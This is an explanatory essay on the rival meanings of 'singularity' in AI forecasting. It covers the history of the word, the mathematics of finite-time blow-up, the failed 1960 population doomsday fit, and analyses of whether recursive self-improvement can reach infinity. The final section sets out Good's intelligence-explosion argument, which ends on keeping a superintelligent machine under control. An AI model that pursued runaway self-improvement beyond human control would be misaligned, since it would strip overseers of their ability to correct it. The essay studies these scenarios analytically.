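# Would the Transition to Superintelligence Be a Singularity? The Rival Meanings of the Word and Their Use in AI Forecasting

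## How the word came to be used of AI

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a transformation of human life that some writers expect technology, above all artificial intelligence, to bring about. They disagree about what it would consist of. Some mean the moment when machines more intelligent than people start designing still better machines. Others mean a date beyond which nobody alive today can foresee anything useful, a growth curve that rises to infinity, or the fastest period so far in an acceleration as old as technology.

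The word's vagueness began to matter in 2026, when several leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, said that the singularity had begun, and critics replied that nobody had defined it. Two people who agree on every fact about that year can still disagree about whether the singularity has started if one means a growth curve and the other means smarter-than-human machines. They can also agree that it has started but expect quite different futures. Telling these cases apart takes some history, because several people who adopted the word changed its meaning.

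### The singularity in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does nearby. The function 1/(10 − t), where t is the number of years from now, has one at t = 10.

| t (years) | Time left until t = 10 | 1/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

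The value only doubles over the first five years, but it grows tenfold in about three days between the last two rows. At t = 10 the formula requires dividing by zero, so it has no value, and at t = 11 it gives −1, which cannot be the size of a population or an economy. Exponential growth, like that of a savings account at fixed interest, eventually exceeds any given size, but its value is finite on every date.

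Not every mathematical singularity involves infinity, though. The function |t|, which makes negative numbers positive, has a value of 0 at t = 0, but it also has a sharp corner there, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Mathematicians can call that corner a singularity because the function is smooth everywhere else.

Physicists use "singularity" for places where the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, stop giving finite answers. The best-known case is the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density of matter. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete, and doubt that anything there is really infinite.

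The event horizon of a black hole is a surface around the centre, and no light or other signal from inside it gets out. Nothing is infinite at the horizon, and an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without feeling anything unusual. The horizon hides things only from observers outside, while at the centre general relativity fails for every observer. So people who say that the future beyond some point is hidden from us are describing a horizon, even when they call it a singularity.

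### Von Neumann, Ulam and Good

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was the earliest known writer to apply the word to technology. He did so in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, who was a founder of game theory and of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

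Many later writers have relied on that one sentence, but it tells us less than they tend to assume. Ulam put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before it, on how the interests of humanity might change, but not in this one, so the wording is Ulam's own. He did not record which of the two friends came up with "singularity", or when they talked. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the memoir's first draft, that he had written it "in haste" to meet a deadline, though there would be time for changes. Nothing in the sentence is about thinking machines, even though von Neumann had spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the memoir.

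In mathematics, "essential singularity" is a technical term for behaviour more erratic than the blow-up in the table above. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value. If Ulam had this in mind, the point of the image would be that anything might happen, more than that something grows very large. But he may equally have meant "essential" in the everyday sense, and it is unclear from the memoir which he intended.

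Later accounts have dropped most of these qualifications. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, in a copy archived in 2014, credited von Neumann with coining the term and attributed Ulam's sentence to him. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* dated the conversation to 1958, the year the obituary came out, but von Neumann had died on 8 February 1957. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) was more careful, saying that von Neumann "may have been the first to use the term".

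I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, supplied the idea that most people now associate with the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends for a book on AI, writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good never used the term "singularity".

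Stafforini quotes a lecture that Good wrote for IBM in 1959, in which he expected an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one. Barrat dates the idea a few years too late, to talks that Good gave around 1962.

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the concept, though not the name. That is fair if "singularity" means the intelligence explosion, as it does for many people. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), for example, opens by remarking that the explosion is "now often known" by that name. But this usage came later, and reading it back into 1965 makes it look as if the word had one meaning from the start.

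### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, turned the image into a name. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*, which said that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a writer that science fiction could no longer extrapolate honestly to a future among the stars, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

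Vinge's image combines two parts of a black hole. The word "singularity" refers to the centre, but the horizon stops outsiders from seeing in.

The *Omni* piece appeared in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary cites that issue and links to an image of the page, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece under 1983 as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates it to January 1993, perhaps because Vinge gave his best-known lecture on the subject in March 1993. He was already being credited with the idea by then. The Historical Dictionary quotes a story from the April 1989 issue of *Analog* in which a character explains the Singularity and attributes it to "Vernor and Vinge" (sic).

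That NASA-sponsored symposium lecture, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), defined the Singularity as a point where we have to throw away our models because "a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of something more intelligent than humans. Vinge described four ways this could happen, and computers were only one of them. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through intimate connections to machines, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than pure AI, and the word became closely tied to AI only later.

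Vinge quoted Good at length and credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway", but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He also quoted Ulam on von Neumann, but thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

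Vinge probably did not get the word from von Neumann. In the 2001 interview, he described looking for precursors when he wrote the NASA lecture, after a decade of using the word, and he mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as one of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because Vinge was a mathematician and could have read the obituary years earlier and forgotten it. Still, it suggests that the two men independently chose the same mathematical term for different things.

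Twelve years after the NASA lecture, Vinge gave a mathematical and a physical reason for choosing the word, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The corner in |t| illustrates this sense, rather than the blow-up in 1/(10 − t). In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, so that what lies beyond is harder to know or predict than what came before. The objection that nothing in the real world can grow to infinity therefore does not apply to Vinge's use of the word, though it may well apply to other people's.

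The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience. He used it in an essay dated January 2001, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and in the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Vinge's lecture had been circulating for years by then, and Kurzweil also traced the idea back to von Neumann and Good. He added the argument that the singularity is a late stage of an exponential process running through the whole history of life and technology, and he extrapolated that trend to predict a singularity in 2045.

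As the word became popular, people also began to confuse the singularity with human-level AI, and they still often do. The Historical Dictionary quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article in which "the Singularity" is Kurzweil's name for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind. Vinge used the name before Kurzweil did, and the description is also wrong, because Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

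### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word had enough meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to sort them. He described three schools of thought and divided each one's beliefs into a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates, on Yudkowsky's list |
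|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than our intuitions suggest | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
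| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and capability surges up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed these together into "Singularity paste". The core claims are broadly compatible, since technology could speed up, produce minds smarter than ours, and then speed up more because of them, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. If the strong Event Horizon claim is right, this is pointless because no one can forecast what such minds will do. If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is right, the curve is far too slow, because it is based on the pace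 of human engineers and machines would now be doing the work at their own pace.

The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict. Anyone who predicts that self-improvement will reach superintelligence before it meets any physical limit is already predicting something about what minds smarter than ours will do.

In 2007, Yudkowsky also asked what follows from a definition of the Singularity, which is still a useful test. Some people had defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. This picks out a moment, but he could find no premises or conclusion that would make it a thesis.

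Yudkowsky's sorting has weaknesses of its own. He wrote that Vinge "coined the word" and that the Event Horizon was therefore its original meaning. Vinge does seem to have coined "technological singularity", but Ulam had used "singularity" in print for technological change 25 years before the *Omni* piece. Vinge also doesn't fit within one school. In his 1993 lecture, he based his forecast on the steady trend in computer hardware (Accelerating Change), expected new minds to build smarter ones on ever shorter time scales (Intelligence Explosion), and concluded that our models would fail (Event Horizon). By 2005 he was describing what lay beyond the Singularity only as "less knowable" than what came before, a much weaker claim than the absolute unpredictability of the strong Event Horizon claim. So the blending of the three meanings came partly from Vinge himself. The encyclopedia entry on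 the Singularity at LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started, still follows his sorting but leaves out his warning that the strong claims conflict.

### The basic terms, and four meanings

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. This second definition is close to Good's "ultraintelligent machine". It is also close to the definition in Brundage's (2015) review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, which describes a system that "vastly exceeds" human intelligence in virtually all areas. Superintelligence could in principle arrive a week after AGI or a century after it.

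Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI. A company whose engineers use AI to write their training code already has a weak form of the loop. Nobody disputes that such loops exist, but people disagree about whether they will speed up or slow to a stop.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by its speed and smoothness. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff lasting years. Even the beginning and end of a soft takeoff, he said, might be "a matter of debate". If he was right, the arguments in 2026 over whether a takeoff has started are not evidence against a soft one.

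This history produced four meanings of "singularity". Three come from Yudkowsky's schools: the intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly through recursive self-improvement; the prediction horizon, beyond which present models cannot be used to predict what happens; and accelerating change, the thesis that technological progress speeds up further progress and has done so throughout history. One can occur without another. An explosion might run for two years and then level off at some physical limit, and people might have foreseen its outcomes quite well. Progress might also keep speeding up for decades without any machine becoming smarter than a person.

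The fourth meaning is the literal mathematical one, a finite-time singularity, in which a modelled quantity grows past every bound by a definite date, as 1/(10 − t) does as t approaches 10. It is missing from Yudkowsky's list and has a separate literature. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette published a paper on a finite-time singularity in world population and economic indices. Vinge included the paper in the reading list for his 2005 talk, with a note that Johansen and Sornette were "coming upon strangeness in the near future, but from a very different direction".

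## The singularity as growth without limit by a finite date

The finite-time singularity is the strictest of the four meanings, and it is attractive because it is exact. People who agree on an equation for growth can work out whether it has a finite-time singularity, and when, whereas they may never settle a disagreement about whether the future is unknowable. A forecaster who uses the word this way can also turn out to be plainly wrong. The best-known forecast of this kind expired on 13 November 2026.

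### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought a human population might instead grow faster per head as it got larger, because people communicate and cooperate, so more of them could be better at protecting themselves from nature.

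The curve that fitted best was very nearly a hyperbola:

population ≈ 179 billion / (t* − t)^0.99, with t* = 2026.87

On a curve like this, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. With 1,000 years left, the population takes about 500 years to double, and with 20 years left, it takes about 10.

The margin of error on t* was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was not meaningful. (2026.87 falls on Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.) The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), took the forecast of an infinite population to be "presumably in jest". But the fit was serious statistics, and it held up for decades. The table compares the 1960 curve with population figures Kremer later compiled.

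| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve over the next decade (% a year) | Actual growth over the next decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.38 | 1.81 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | – | – |

The total world population was still on course for doomsday in 1990, but its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, slipped just below the forecast curve in the 1970s and fallen far below it in the 1980s. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 paper in *Science* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, was correct only because the population had built up a lead earlier. The acceleration that the forecast depended on had stopped about 20 years before the paper appeared.

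The population dropped below the curve in the mid-1990s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still had it above the curve in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the crossing to around 1993. The gap then widened quickly because the curve was reaching its steep part. The curve gives about 200 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. United Nations projections now show the population peaking near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

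The data also fixed the date less firmly than the 5.5-year margin implied. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model on the physics site rf.mokslasplius.lt, suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, which also fits reasonably well by eye.

### Why the population curve bent

Von Foerster and his colleagues were engineers and offered only a sketch of why growth should speed up. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population, which has more potential inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. For most of history, better technology soon led to larger populations rather than higher incomes, because the population grew until it had used up the extra food. Together these assumptions make the population's percentage growth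 rate proportional to its size.

Kremer found this pattern over a very long period. Before farming, the world's population grew by less than 0.001% a year. It grew by about 0.07% a year between the year 1 and 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. The early figures are guesses, but there is little doubt that growth was very slow then.

Kremer also tested the theory on regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the ice age. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer put the odds of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120. Five regions that differ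 in many other ways are a small sample, but the test does not rely on estimates of the prehistoric population.

Kremer noted that his simplest equation would also give an infinite population in finite time. His fuller model avoids this. In it, people can only have children so fast, so technology eventually grows faster than the population and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people start having fewer children and population growth slows. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, IBTimes UK reports. Better technology stopped producing more people, which broke the feedback loop between population and ideas.

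AI could replace that link. If software can do research, better software means more AI researchers on the same computers, without anyone having to be born and raised. This is the main reason hyperbolic growth, after failing as a forecast of population, has come back as a hypothesis about AI.

### The growth equation

Most models of the AI version start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. All three cases in the next table start at A = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, so they begin at the same speed.

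| t (years) | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no value |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. At p = 1/2, for example, A grows as the square of time. When p is 1, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

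For p = 2, dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1 − 1/A = 0.1t, so A = 10/(10 − t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the infinitely many doublings together take 10 years. Von Foerster's fit corresponds to a p of about 2.01.

For any p above 1, the date is t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. With the numbers above, p = 1.1 gives a singularity after 100 years and p = 1.01 gives one after 1,000. So a small error in p near 1 can move the predicted date by centuries, or remove it.

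There is no particular reason why real progress should follow a power of A, though. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A) for some other function f, which stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb all the way from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral converges to a finite number, there is a singularity at that date; otherwise there is none. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the requirement that the integral converge the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most careful treatment so far of what the strict meaning requires.

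If f(A) = A log A, the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. A still eventually outgrows every exponential, because its proportional growth rate, log A, rises without limit. Starting from A = 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Ord thinks an equation like this could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows. Kurzweil preferred this kind of equation to ones that reach infinity at a finite date.

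Within the family of continuous equations, A log A is a rare exception. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is enough to bring the singularity back. But A log A shows that super-exponential growth does not imply a finite-time singularity, though people often assume it does. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is explosive, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite in every month.

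### What happens when each round takes time

Continuous equations assume that every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a company trains a model, uses it to help build the next one, and benefits only when the next one is running. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they were 30 metres apart, the volume would climb in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI the steps may last months or years.

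Let A_n be capability after n rounds of the loop, so that A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n). Suppose f(A) = A², which gave a singularity in the continuous case. Starting from 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and the next number has 14 digits. But every number in the sequence is finite, because it is a finite start plus a finite number of finite gains. If each round takes a year, A is finite in every year, and this remains true for a faster-growing f.

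The only way left to reach infinity by a given date is to fit infinitely many rounds in before it, which means that the rounds have to keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that a singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows past every bound as the number of rounds increases.

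The proof has three cases. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and they produce a finite capability. If capability has an upper bound, more rounds cannot raise it past that bound. If the total time is finite and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds finish by some date and raise capability past every level.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, they shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total time to be finite. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total grows without limit. There is then no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by a huge factor. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if each round adds only a small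 and shrinking amount of capability, such as 1/n. A singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds shorten, rather than on how much each one achieves.

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning theory, had described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. Once the speed has doubled, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, at which point speed is infinite.

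Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to build and test the new chips.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Date with no minimum (years) | Date with a three-month minimum (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million × | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

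With the minimum in place, there is no singularity. From the fourth doubling onwards, growth is an ordinary exponential, though still very fast at 16-fold a year. A singularity would require the doubling times in the column without a minimum, where the twentieth doubling takes about two minutes, including the design and manufacture of the chips.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that Solomonoff's argument does not need speeds to double each round. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, then 6 months, then about 12 weeks, and the total is about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total has no limit. The total also has no limit, in either Moravec's version or Solomonoff's, if rounds have a minimum length.

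Ord thinks it very unlikely that the rounds of improvement could shrink towards zero. Some loops in AI are already short. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. The short loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects their gains to end quickly unless the slower loops also make progress. His conclusion is a judgement about engineering rather than a theorem, but it is hard to see what would overturn it, because even a loop of a few seconds has a minimum length.

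Ord's result does not seem to depend on dividing progress into rounds. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats progress as continuous but assumes that better software adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. It proves that any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. Growth is still super-exponential. With a delay of three months and the paper's illustrative parameters, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold gain would become a ten-thousandfold gain in about half a year. The proof does not cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback. Anyone defending the strict singularity probably has to argue that such feedback exists and would not run out.

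A related mistake is to track the doubling time instead of the generation time. Suppose each round takes a year and squares capability, from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. The doubling time halves every year and approaches zero. This resembles Solomonoff's example, but there is no singularity because the rounds never get shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

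Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion that involves no finite-time singularity at any stage. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential for a while. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling. This ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself, since limits on chips, algorithms or training data might be reached first.

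### Infinite on which scale?

The variable A in the equations represents how capable an AI system is, but capability has no obvious numerical scale, and some of the shapes that people see in AI progress depend on the scale they choose. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, it is equally correct to say that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

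The strict meaning has an advantage here because a singularity remains under many changes of scale that would change whether growth counts as faster than exponential. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes linear, and super-exponential growth may no longer be super-exponential. But if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, on the same date.

Whether progress goes to infinity by a finite date can depend on how it is measured. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 90% of tasks of some kind, and its success rate rises by one percentage point a year. The rate reaches 100% after ten years. But the average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and goes to infinity at ten. It follows the hyperbola 100/(10 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes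 at that kind of task.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole gave infinities at both the event horizon and the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came only from the choice of coordinates, and that a better choice removed it. They call this a coordinate singularity, and the one at the centre an essential singularity. The infinity in tasks per failure is of the coordinate kind. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task AI can complete, is somewhat similar and could go to infinity while the system still lacked important human abilities.

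So a measure of AI can complete a finite-time singularity in the real world. But the measures that can do this most easily are narrow, and a singularity in them would matter least.

### A spread of dates, and how late an observer would know

Suppose the obstacles described so far do not apply, and growth does follow dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1. Li and colleagues asked how precisely anyone could forecast the date of the singularity, and how early anyone could tell it was coming. They replaced the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and their average rate of arrival is proportional to capability raised to the power ε, where ε = p − 1. They used ε = 0.39, which comes from another group's central estimates of the returns ratio, and set the initial pace to one doubling per 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth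 equation gives a singularity after 16.65 months.

Randomness in this model turns the singularity's single date into a distribution of possible dates, but does not affect whether a singularity happens. The last two columns of the table are for an observer trying to distinguish accelerating growth from a steady exponential, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Size of each improvement | Mean time to the singularity (months) | Middle 90% of outcomes (months) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time left at that point (months) |
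|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, their random delays mostly cancel out and the date is fairly predictable, but if it consists of a few large breakthroughs, the date could fall almost anywhere. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining.

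That assumes ε is known exactly. If ε might be close to zero, the date might be extremely late, as in the earlier example, where p = 1.01 gave 1,000 years. Li and colleagues show that this possibility makes the average waiting time infinite, even if a singularity is certain to happen eventually.

For small improvements, they derive a formula for the number that an observer has to see:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), with ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

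Here h is the size of each improvement, log is the natural logarithm, and ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. The confidence level is set by z, which is 1.645 for a 5% error. For improvements of 10%, log(1.1) is 0.0953, so ℓ = 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. The cube root of 12z² is 3.19 and ℓ^(−2/3) is 8.98, so their product is 28.6, or about 29 improvements. The exact answer, in the table, is 30.

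On average, the thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months, compared with about 18.6 at a steady pace. By then capability has grown about 17-fold and improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start. So even this observer can't be sure of the acceleration until about two-thirds of the expected time has passed.

Unlike real observers, the observer in this model knows the initial rate and the size of the possible acceleration, sees each improvement as it happens, and makes a single decision at the end. Real observers rely on model releases, benchmark scores and whatever companies choose to publish. But they can also examine the process itself, for example how much research AI is doing, which the model leaves out. Li and colleagues say that their figures are not forecasts, and that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data.

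The test distinguishes acceleration from steady growth, but it cannot show that the acceleration leads to a singularity. In the table for Solomonoff's example, the columns with and without a minimum round length are identical for the first 3.75 years. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how it behaves all the way up. As Ord points out, no measurement over a finite period can therefore settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

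### Fitting a hyperbola to AI

A half-joking blog post shows what happens when someone makes those assumptions anyway. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models
- the number of tokens (chunks of text) that a dollar buys
- the gaps between major model releases
- the share of code written by the assistant Copilot
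- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI

The post gives the date of the singularity to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown.

Of the five measures, only the count of papers about emergence affected the result, as it was the only one that fitted best at a definite date. For the other four, the fit kept improving as the date of the singularity moved further into the future, because straight lines fitted those data best and a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line. Pedersen realised that any date from these four would just be the edge of the range that the program had searched, and the forecast did jump there when the count of papers was removed. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, correcting them did not change the date.

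Pedersen concluded that researchers' excitement was accelerating while the machines improved steadily. Even that gives the method too much credit. The post rejects exponential curves at the outset because they never reach infinity, which assumes the conclusion. A hyperbola's formula includes a date at which it becomes infinite, so fitting one to any rising series will produce a date, even if it is only the edge of the search range. The date is meaningful only if the hyperbola has been compared with other curves and there is some reason to think it is the right one. Von Foerster was wrong even with 2,000 years of data and an argument about cooperation, and Pedersen's Copilot series had only two data points.

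### If nothing real becomes infinite

The objection that nothing real becomes infinite applies to the strict meaning of the word, but not to Vinge's. There cannot be infinitely many people, and an AI system on a finite number of chips cannot do infinitely many calculations per second. A singularity in the strict sense may therefore seem impossible and not worth discussing.

Ord replies that he is not sure anyone in the field believes capability will actually reach infinity. A model can work well over a limited range. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially until they run short of food, and biologists do not reject the exponential model just because it implies that the bacteria would eventually fill the universe. Capability might likewise follow a hyperbola closely through many orders of magnitude and then depart from it. The singularity then only marks where the model must have failed, as at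 the centre of a black hole. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) similarly describes the 1960 date as the limit of the formula rather than a countdown.

This is a good reply, but if the singularity is only the latest date by which the model has to fail, the model can't be used to predict how much growth happens first. The population curve was a good guide for nearly 2,000 years, and then growth fell below it some 50 years before the singularity, when there were fewer than 4 billion people. The population has only a little more than doubled since. A hyperbola for AI might fail after a similarly modest gain or after a millionfold one, and the equation would look the same in both cases. The size of the gain depends on the minimum length of a round and the height of the ceiling, and those are questions about chips, data and experiments.

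Growth could be dangerous even if it never became infinite. Ord ends his paper by pointing out that AI could speed up research dangerously without changing the shape of the curve. If it made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

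## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is growth caused by recursive self-improvement, whatever curve the growth follows. Chalmers regards such an explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not anything becomes infinite. Good made the original argument for it in only a few lines of his 1965 paper.

### Good's argument

Set out in steps, Good argued as follows:

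1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

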